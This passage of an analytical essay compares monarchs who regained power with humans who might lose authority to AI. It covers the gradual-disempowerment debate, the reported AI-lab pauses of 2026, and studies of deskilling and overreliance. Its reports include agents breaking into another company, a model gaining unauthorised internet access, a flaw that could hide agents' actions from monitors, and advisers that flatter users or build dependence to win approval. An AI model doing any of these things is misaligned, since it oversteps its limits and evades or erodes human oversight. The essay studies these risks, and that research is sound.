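| 2 | 0.60 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 23 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 33 |

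The concession more than triples over five deals, which roughly matches how the Thai palace's position improved under Sarit and his successors. But the gains shrink each time, and even an endorsement that guaranteed victory would be worth only 50. The monarch can get more only if *p* falls, meaning the ally becomes less able to rule without him. This had probably happened to the Thai generals by 2017, after two coups in the throne's name. The men who restored the Japanese emperor probably had a high *p*, which would explain why they kept control of most decisions.

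The same reasoning explains why monarchs are weak in parliamentary systems. A prime minister with a secure majority has a *p* close to 1, so a royal endorsement can add almost nothing. When no party has a majority, *p* falls, and the endorsement of a king like Malaysia's becomes valuable. The endorsement loses that value when the next election produces a clear winner.

### The cases side by side

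The table below includes eleven rises in royal power and five failed attempts. "Partly" under foreign help means that other states tolerated the attempt without assisting it. "No" can also mean that the record contains no sign the condition mattered. Some cells depend on judgment, and another reader might change several of them.

| Case | Formal powers | Dependent ally | Own money | Weak rivals | Threat to leave | Able holder with time | Foreign help | Result |
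|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1772 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Lasted until 1809 |
| Bulgaria, 1935 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Lasted until 1943 |
| Nepal, 1951 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasted until 1990 |
| Iran, 1953 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Lasted until 1979 |
| Thailand, 1957–1973 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Led to arbitration |
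| Thailand, from 1973 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Weaker after 2006 |
| Liechtenstein, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Continuing |
| Nepal, 2002–2005 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Collapsed in 2006 |
| Thailand, from 2016 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Continuing |
| Malaysia, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Depends on each parliament |
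| Tonga, 2024 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Continuing |
| Sweden, 1756 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Failed |
| Denmark, 1920 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Failed |
| Thailand, 1951 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Failed |
| Greece, December 1967 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | Failed |
| Luxembourg, 2008 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Failed |

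A dependent ally is the condition that comes closest to being necessary. Ten of the eleven monarchs who gained power clearly had one, and none of the five who failed did. Weak rivals were present in almost the same cases, and the two conditions are hard to separate because the ally often comes from a split among the rivals, as in Bulgaria.

Monarchs had formal powers in four of the five failures, compared with five of the eleven successes. These powers probably don't cause failure. A monarch who has only a legal right is tempted to act on it without support, as Christian X of Denmark and Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg did. Foreign help and a threat to leave clearly helped in particular cases, but most of the successful monarchs succeeded without them.

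### What makes a recovery last

Financial independence is more clearly linked to how long a recovery lasts than to whether it happens. Of the three recoveries in the table with full financial independence, two are continuing and the third lasted more than thirty years. Laws and property can outlast a monarch, but power gained through his own ability ends when he dies, as Boris's did in Bulgaria.

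An ally can become a burden once the monarch is in charge. Huntington argued that modernising kings need to concentrate power to reform their countries, but that reform creates educated groups who want a share of that power, which a centralised monarchy cannot give them. As the king loses the support of these groups, he relies more on the army, which can then demand more in return. After the Ethiopian army saved Emperor Haile Selassie from a coup in 1960, he had to accept its demand for higher pay. In Iran in 1962, the prime minister, Ali Amini, wanted to cut the army from 200,000 men to 150,000 to help pay for land reform. The Shah refused to make the cut and let Amini go.

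Huntington also named six countries where kings had recently reasserted themselves: Iran, Morocco, Nepal, Afghanistan, Bhutan and Greece. The list is useful because he made it before anyone knew how these reigns would end. By 2008 four of the six had abolished the monarchy, and Bhutan's king had handed the government to an elected parliament. Only Morocco's king still rules. In Afghanistan, King Zahir dismissed his cousin Mohammed Daoud as prime minister in 1963 and barred the royal family from politics. Daoud overthrew him ten years later. Not all six kings had been ceremonial beforehand, but their reigns suggest that kings can regain power more easily than they can keep it.

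Small countries may be an exception. Corbett and colleagues find that over half of the world's roughly twenty absolute or semi-absolute monarchies have fewer than 1.5 million people. They argue this is because people in small states are wary of upheaval and tend to know their ruler as a person, so he does not easily become a distant symbol of oppression. In Bhutan, the king introduced elections although many of his subjects preferred that he keep ruling, and his standing rose.

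*Country size and the survival of authoritarian monarchies* (Jugl, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about violent overthrow since 1946, partly by comparing Jordan with Egypt. According to Bocconi University's summary, Egypt's monarchy faced too many opposition groups to watch, win over or repress, and one of them, the Free Officers, removed King Farouk in 1952. By the summary's account, size cannot explain why the monarchies of Morocco and Saudi Arabia have survived, since each country has more than 30 million people. Thailand does not fit the argument well either. Small size also seems to protect the throne more than it protects any particular division of power. Corbett and colleagues thought Tonga had reached a new balance in which the king played no part in cabinet decisions, but he has since regained influence over defence and foreign affairs.

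Better communications may have made royal power harder to keep everywhere. Gerring, Wig and colleagues (2021), in *Why Monarchy?*, argue that hereditary rule once solved a coordination problem, because people who lived far apart and could not easily communicate could still agree on who the king was. Once newspapers and radio let leaders address everyone at once, other ways of choosing a ruler became workable. In a manuscript version of *Why Monarchy?*, monarchies had about 42 percent lower odds of breaking down than other regimes between 1800 and 1920, but about 54 percent higher odds from 1920 to 2006. The later difference shrinks, and could be due to chance, when they leave out cases where a monarchy became a republic. They also find that monarchy became less common as radios spread, although many other things were changing at the same time.

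Private radio stations helped bring down Gyanendra, which fits this theory. Bhumibol's career fits it less well, since American film teams promoted him in the villages and he ended the crisis of 1992 on television. Mass communication seems to hurt monarchs who cannot control what people hear about them. For most of his reign, Bhumibol had generals and a strict law against insulting the monarchy to help him control this.

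Unlike other autocrats, monarchs who are losing can give up power and keep the throne. *Why Monarchies Still Reign* (2023) finds that monarchies fall to coups and wars like other autocracies, but less often to revolutionary protest, because a transition to ceremonial monarchy can satisfy the opposition without removing the ruler. The Carnegie Endowment noted in April 2011 that analysts had begun to see monarchies as safer than republics, after protests had removed the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt. Giving up power to keep the throne only works if the monarch is trusted, and a monarch who takes power back loses that trust, as Gyanendra did.

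### The monarchs who never recovered

Most of the cases in the table are there because something dramatic happened, so they are a poor sample for judging causes. Suppose that 45 of 50 ceremonial monarchies keep wide formal powers, and that five monarchs, all among those 45, regain power. Studying only those five could make formal powers look decisive, even though only 11 percent of the monarchs who had them (5 of 45) recovered power.

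*Monarchy and Democracy in Liechtenstein* (Paynter, 2021) lists twelve sovereign monarchies in Europe today. Two, Andorra and the Vatican, are not hereditary, and the rulers of Liechtenstein and Monaco have real power. The other eight monarchs are largely ceremonial. Several still have sweeping formal powers, but none has regained power for long since 1945. They have mostly lacked a politician or general who could win only with their help. This supports the argument about allies but does not prove it, because these countries also have strong parties, obedient armies and parliaments that control public money.

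The sample is also too small for any statistical method to separate the effects of the seven conditions. Each can be present or absent, which gives 128 possible combinations, but the table has only sixteen rows, and three of them are about the same Thai palace since 1957. Failed attempts are surely missing too, since a king who privately asked his generals for help and was refused had good reason to keep quiet about it.

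Large datasets don't yet show how often ceremonial monarchs partly recover power. *Why Monarchy?* covers the whole world from 1700 but classifies each state as either a monarchy or a republic, and counts ceremonial monarchies such as Britain and Sweden as republics. Its list of countries whose monarchs still hold power includes Liechtenstein and Tonga but not Thailand, so it misses the partial recoveries under Bhumibol and Vajiralongkorn.

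Two cases from outside the table are a better check. In July 1943 King Victor Emmanuel III of Italy, who had deferred to Mussolini for two decades, dismissed him and had him arrested. In August 1944 King Michael of Romania, who was 22 and had been a figurehead since 1940, did the same to the dictator Ion Antonescu. Both kings had the backing of army officers who needed royal authority to act, and both dictators had lost support because they were losing a war. Whether the king was able and had time mattered less, since Michael was young and Victor Emmanuel was 73 and had long been passive.

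Neither recovery lasted. Italians voted to abolish the monarchy in 1946, after their king had spent twenty years approving what Mussolini did. In Romania, where Soviet troops had arrived within days of the arrest, a communist-led government forced Michael to abdicate at the end of 1947.

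## Whether people sidelined by AI systems could take authority back

King Michael of Romania could remove a dictator in 1944 because army officers were ready to carry out his order. If AI systems came to do most of the work of companies, armies and ministries, people might keep the legal right to give orders but have no such officers to carry them out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose influence in a similar way, step by step, as AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power by machines.

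Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled those roles, people would have only their votes and purchases to protect them. Losing influence over the economy, politics or culture would also weaken people in the other two, since money buys political influence and culture shapes what people vote for. They think the loss could be "effectively irreversible".

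In some gradual scenarios, nobody tries to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes one by a writer named Krook in which people hand decisions to AI systems and never challenge them. The royal cases give some reason to doubt that everyone would be so passive. Even Adolf Frederick of Sweden, who had almost no power left, went on strike in 1768 and won.

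### The argument from the royal cases

An optimist could build an argument on those cases with four premises:

1. People keep the legal right to decide.
2. Whoever carries out orders would obey a human who overrode the usual routine.
3. Some powerful party would still need human endorsement.
4. People would make the attempt before their cooperation became dispensable.

If all these premises hold, sidelined decision-makers, who keep the legal right to decide while AI systems decide in practice, could recover authority much as Gustav III or the Thai palace did. The premises differ in importance. Monarchs could regain power without strong formal rights, but nearly all who succeeded had an ally who needed them. Timing matters because others must still obey the sidelined decision-makers, and an ally must still need them, when they act.

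### Keeping the legal right to decide

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He expects the people with formal power over the state to keep it unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. He accepts that most citizens could lose influence, because a government that no longer needs their labour has less reason to look after them. But he thinks power would then concentrate among a few officials, executives and owners of capital. He cannot see a concrete way for presidents and the heads of AI companies to lose power too.

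In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit asked why formal power should keep translating into real power. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in the duties and could spend the revenue. Officials still collect it in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer controls the duties or how the revenue is spent.

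Most of Europe's monarchies fit Kulveit's description, so Davidson needs to explain why presidents and executives who kept their titles could still enforce their decisions, when most kings eventually could not.

Another participant objected that English and French kings did not lose power subtly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers because they knew what could happen if they refused. On this view, the proper parallel is AI systems violently overthrowing some governments and others then surrendering peacefully. The objection is sound for Britain and France, but it applies less well to Norway and Sweden, where twentieth-century kings lost their say over governments without a revolution. Because kings have lost power in both ways, these cases can't settle which one a loss of power to AI would resemble.

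The premise that people keep the legal right to decide is probably the safest of the four, since letting them keep their titles requires giving up very little. But the right is safe only as long as people don't use it to block anything important. After Luxembourg's grand duke said in 2008 that he would not approve a euthanasia law, parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

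### Who would carry out the order

Every monarch who regained power did so through other people, such as guards officers, judges, members of parliament or voters. Kulveit and colleagues see the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders as a limit on what a state can do to its own people, and automation would remove that limit. If machines had run the Swedish treasury in 1768 and accepted the council's stamp, the king's strike would probably have failed.

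Automation could also make it easier to take authority back. Human subordinates defied both King Constantine of Greece and King Gyanendra of Nepal. An AI system built to obey a particular office-holder would have no career to protect and no subordinates who might mutiny, so a sidelined minister with such a system might only need to give the order.

Whether people could take authority back depends largely on whom the AI systems obey. Kulveit expects systems inside institutions to serve the institution's interests over those of the person nominally in charge. In his view, if the US government's systems are loyal to the state in general, no human has real power, and officials merely approve what the systems propose. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, he said, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight. In response, Davidson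 asked why office-holders would not see the danger coming and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

The rule of countersignature suggests a compromise, because it makes officials loyal to a procedure rather than to one person. Engineers could likewise build a government's AI systems to accept an override approved by, say, both the cabinet and a court. Sidelined people would then depend on rules written while people still had influence, and on nobody having secretly changed them since. An override quick enough for an emergency would also be useful to someone planning a coup. Davidson considers AI-assisted coups a more serious danger than gradual disempowerment.

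### Whether anyone would still need human endorsement

In the bargaining model, an actor concedes nothing for an endorsement it doesn't need, and the same applies to an organisation run largely by AI systems. Suppose the organisation has a 90 percent chance of getting what it wants without public approval and a 92 percent chance with approval. For a prize worth 100, it would concede at most 100 × (1 − 0.90/0.92), or about 2, compared with 33 for the coup leader in the earlier example.

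David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he said that nations were competing, and those that educated their people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. Duvenaud fears that people will become a "useless head of state" of a machine economy they do not understand.

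Kulveit and colleagues offer a present-day comparison with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on taxpayers. Kuwait is one example. The comparison probably understates the problem, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks.

Davidson answers that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition between systems that are easy to copy could push their pay down to the cost of the computing they run on, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would have the money, so the economy would keep producing what they want.

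Kulveit replied that this makes everything depend on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect taxes. Another participant added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Duvenaud compares people in this position to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits he has no decisive argument against people drawing a small income from the machine economy forever. But that income would not in itself give them authority, just as Europe's ceremonial monarchs live comfortably on public money and still sign what ministers send them.

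Rivalry could keep human endorsement valuable for longer. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's post pointed out that medieval royal courts lasted because the great lords needed somewhere to settle disputes among themselves. Two evenly matched companies, or two factions in a government, might compete for the approval of voters or judges, as Malaysian politicians competed for the king's approval when nobody had a secure majority. That approval would still have to change something, such as which side the remaining human soldiers, officials and customers support, so neither rival would gain by seeking it once AI systems had replaced these people.

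Even if Davidson is right, most people would be in a weak position, because a small group that controlled the government and its AI systems would need the public's cooperation about as little as AI systems in charge would. Davidson counts this outcome as a concentration of power and agrees that it is a real risk. He and Kulveit therefore disagree more about whether any human would still be in charge than about what could happen to ordinary citizens. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power in a world that had solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He had spent a couple of days on the question, so the estimate is little more than his opinion.

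Davidson also made the best case he could for the other side. In it, about twenty AI developers compete, and their systems serve people imperfectly but do not seek power. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them to systems that tell them the truth. Hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree on a remedy, but they increasingly believe that nothing is wrong. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

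### Acting in time

Davidson's most practical claim is that people can deal with the problem as it emerges. A coup or a takeover by hostile AI might become obvious only when it was too late to resist, but gradual disempowerment would take years, during which people would understand it better and could use AI to help them respond. They would also have a strong motive to stop it if everyone were losing power.

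*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink so subtly that nobody would notice before people had already given up their authority. Duvenaud explains why warning signs might come late. He expects the early years to feel good for the average person, with cheaper goods, better services and politicians who represent voters better because they have AI advisers. He expects the frightening phase to begin only when people and machines start competing for something scarce, such as land or energy.

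Suppose people can force concessions by withholding their work as long as they do at least 40 percent of the work an institution depends on, and the danger becomes obvious when their share has fallen to 60 percent. If the share falls by 5 points a year, they have four years to act. If it falls by 2 points a year, they have ten. But if the danger becomes obvious only at 30 percent, they have no time at either speed. Davidson's argument therefore holds only if the decline is slow and the danger becomes obvious while people can still force concessions.

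People might also see the danger early but be unable to act on it. Duvenaud expects voters to worry about their jobs from the start and every politician to promise protection, but he thinks competition with other countries would leave governments no workable way to slow automation. He concludes that societies have to improve their forecasting, coordination and government before people lose power in practice.

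*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate when the loss of human authority becomes irreversible. Human institutions in the simulation pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. The model assumes that such a point exists and is not fitted to any real institution, so the figures are only as reliable as its assumptions.

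*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence is left. Delegating decisions, even on a large scale, does not meet that standard by itself, because people might still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement. By this definition, it is easy to call a loss of power permanent too early. The Swedish crown looked beaten in 1756, only sixteen years before Gustav III's coup. But Gustav could still find officers to follow him, and an automated state might leave nobody able to do the same.

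### A population in place of a king

Gustav III could decide by himself to recover his power, but humanity cannot because it has "no defined locus of authority". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which uses that phrase, argues that humanity's goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions, and that it can lose control through many small delegations, each of which may be reasonable. To take authority back, a population would first have to agree that it had lost it and decide who should hold it next.

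The Nepali uprising of April 2006 is a better parallel than any royal coup, because it succeeded only once the parties and the Maoists coordinated their plans. But if AI systems had run the ministries and the national bank, the nineteen-day strike could have left both open.

Davidson thinks coordination would be easier than this suggests, because only a few leading states and AI companies would have to agree. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a partner who broke an agreement, and truthful AI advisers could warn them all of the danger. Critics in the discussion replied that the parties would still have to divide the gains from cooperating, which has no obviously correct solution, and that leaders already regularly ignore good advice. One thought some leaders would knowingly let their AI systems take over after a century in exchange for wealth and power until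 then.

A population also has advantages that no king had. One man's death or arrest can end a monarchy's return to power, as it did in Bulgaria and Sweden. Nobody can arrest an entire electorate, and its claims don't depend on one able person living for decades. Many of the monarchs also had to overcome the public's elected representatives, whereas people who wanted control back from AI systems would be acting for the public. These advantages would help people more in keeping authority than in regaining it from a system that can run without them.

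### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading AI developers repeatedly stopped or postponed their own work. The series began in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

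In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October, eleven days after stopping. During the pause, OpenAI also withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

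Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

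These decisions are good evidence that people could still stop the development of AI in 2026, even when stopping had serious drawbacks. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The decisions also count somewhat against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible, since Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

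But the pauses are weak evidence about sidelined people, because the executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had not been sidelined. They controlled the computers, and human employees carried out their instructions. They overcame resistance from rivals, investors and deadlines. Their decisions resemble those of a prime minister with a majority more than those of a king who has recovered his veto.

The companies mostly postponed models that nobody outside the companies was using yet, and Anthropic's existing models remained available to customers. Switching off a system that a ministry or a hospital relied on every day would be a harder test. OpenAI came closest to this when it cut off tools that its own researchers were using, and it restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly.

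The pauses were also short and partial. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay, and that Amodei believes only a law would make the whole industry comply.

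Outsiders could not fully check what the pauses achieved. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* in October 2026. People who cannot see what an AI system is doing may not know when to override it.

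Stopping is likely to become harder as developers rely more on their own systems. UNN reports that METR found Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, so doing the same research without AI would cut the pace by almost half. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would be easiest while its employees could still do most of the work themselves.

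## Whether people who have stopped deciding can still decide

People who have long relied on AI could regain the authority to make decisions but have little practice in making them. Gyanendra had a similar problem in Nepal, where he came to the throne with no experience of government. King Bhumibol, by contrast, had decades of practice before he ended Thailand's crisis of 1992.

People who rely on advice can lose the skill to do the task unaided, knowledge of what is going on that doesn't come from the adviser, or the confidence to overrule advice that seems wrong. They can lose one of these and keep the others. A doctor may still be able to find a tumour but hesitate to contradict a machine, while a minister may be willing to overrule advice but have no figures of her own.

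### Skill: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. The system ran only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

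Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before they started using the AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. The drop remained when the researchers allowed for the patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it.

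Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, offered another explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The clinics did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones.

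One of the study's own figures partly supports the critics. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also below the earlier 28.4 percent, though this difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by about 8 points on average, so something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered detection in both groups. But the same pattern would appear if doctors had grown careless both with and without the AI, and the study's data don't show which explanation is right.

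A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then worked without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

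| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was measurably better or worse at the end than at the start. Six doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often.

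The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The trial may also have been a weak test. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, and people who never came to depend on a system are unlikely to lose skill by using it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

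Other evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, calls the findings on deskilling inconsistent.

Even a temporary loss would matter to someone who had to take over suddenly, for example after a cyberattack disabled the AI. Neither study covers people who never learned to work without AI. Most ceremonial monarchs resemble those people more than they resemble the Polish doctors, because they inherited an office that had already lost its power.

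### Telling good advice from bad

Overruling an adviser helps only if a person can tell when the advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model gave correct advice in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode about 39 percent of the wrong advice and about 28 percent of the correct advice. Because correct advice was three times as common, roughly two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes. They followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in 64 percent of trials, so they would have done better by always following the advice.

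These people were willing to overrule the AI, but they had no reliable way of knowing when they should. Presenting the advice in more detail changed how often they followed it but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. People who see only the AI's answer and its reasons lack a second source, which Bhumibol had in his network of allies.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI model answered 46 correctly. When people saw the model's two candidate answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, where human correction mattered most, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The paper calls this overreliance, though people did no worse on average than they had without help.

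### The confidence to overrule advice

People may also stop using judgment they still have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people who could consult an AI almost never said they did not know the answer, although the AI's advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so some of them must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

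When the experimenters paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more. The paper concludes that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity. That should help anyone hoping to take decisions back, because changing incentives can restore willingness faster than training can restore skill, although payment only partly removed the effect.

Incentives at work may also encourage people to defer. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that an expert who overrules an AI may have to defend that decision if it proves wrong, so agreeing can seem safer. A ceremonial monarch has a similar reason to follow ministers' advice, because the ministers then answer for the result.

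### What Claude's users handed over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use rather than the artificial situations of the experiments. It covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations, and they checked the method against human ratings.

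They regard people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. By this definition, losing a skill does not necessarily disempower someone. People who forget how to navigate by the stars lose nothing important if they have satellite navigation. This is a sensible way to judge everyday life, but someone trying to do without the AI system needs the skills they have lost, like a sailor whose satellite receiver has failed.

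Serious cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one in 2,000 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. In about one in 5,500, the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

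Users often asked for this kind of help, such as moral verdicts on their partners or complete scripts for what to say next, and usually accepted what they got. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was low when users had acted against their values, but not when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. A company that relied on such ratings would get little warning that users were forming false beliefs.

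In the rated sample, the share of conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating changed.

The low rates are some evidence that most people keep their own judgment when they use Claude. But the study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person over several years. It could also detect harm only when the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so the true rates are probably higher.

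### A model of growing reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a mathematical model of the slow change that single conversations cannot reveal. The AI in the model can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance then changes as follows:

next *ε* = (1 − *δ*) × *ε* + *η* × (1 − *ε*)

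Here *δ* is the rate at which reliance fades, and *η* is how strongly the adviser's message encourages reliance. If *η* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 54 percent of the time after ten rounds, and eventually about two-thirds of the time.

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can be sure of getting whatever her adviser says. In the simplest example, she chooses in each round between a hard task that she values and an easy one that she does not. Alone, she always chooses the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one and she follows the advice 54 percent of the time, she does the hard task in only 46 percent of rounds. If she always follows the advice, she can't count on doing the hard task at all, and her position resembles that of a ceremonial monarch.

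An adviser rewarded for approval has a reason to encourage reliance, because people who already defer to it rate it higher. But messages that build dependence are slightly less useful and lower its ratings at first, so encouraging reliance raises its total approval only if the relationship lasts. With Oberman's numbers, a session must last at least sixteen rounds. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and an outside limit on its influence reduces how much the person can lose. Neither undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed, and the people who enforce the limit may rely on AI themselves.

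The result depends on three assumptions:

- The adviser is as harmful as it can be. A helpful one could leave the person better off even as the outcome she can guarantee gets worse.
- The adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone, so gaining influence never restricts it.
- When the person does not follow the advice, she acts as if she had not heard it. She cannot, for example, guess from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

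The last assumption excludes learning, the main way advice could make someone more capable. But the model also leaves out the decay of unused skills, which would make her losses larger. It proves that reliance weakens a person's guarantee under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how much real users lose.

### How much of AI research AI systems lead

The people who build AI systems should be among the best able to judge and correct them. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

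These figures suggest that researchers at both companies still get plenty of practice, though Anthropic's share grew very quickly over six months. A count of interventions does not show how hard they were, and correcting a flawed experiment takes much more skill than restarting a stalled program.

Both companies also measured this themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so its managers depend partly on Claude to learn how much they depend on it. The figure may be right, but a manager who wanted to check it would need people who could still assess the work without Claude.

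### Whether AI advisers could restore competence

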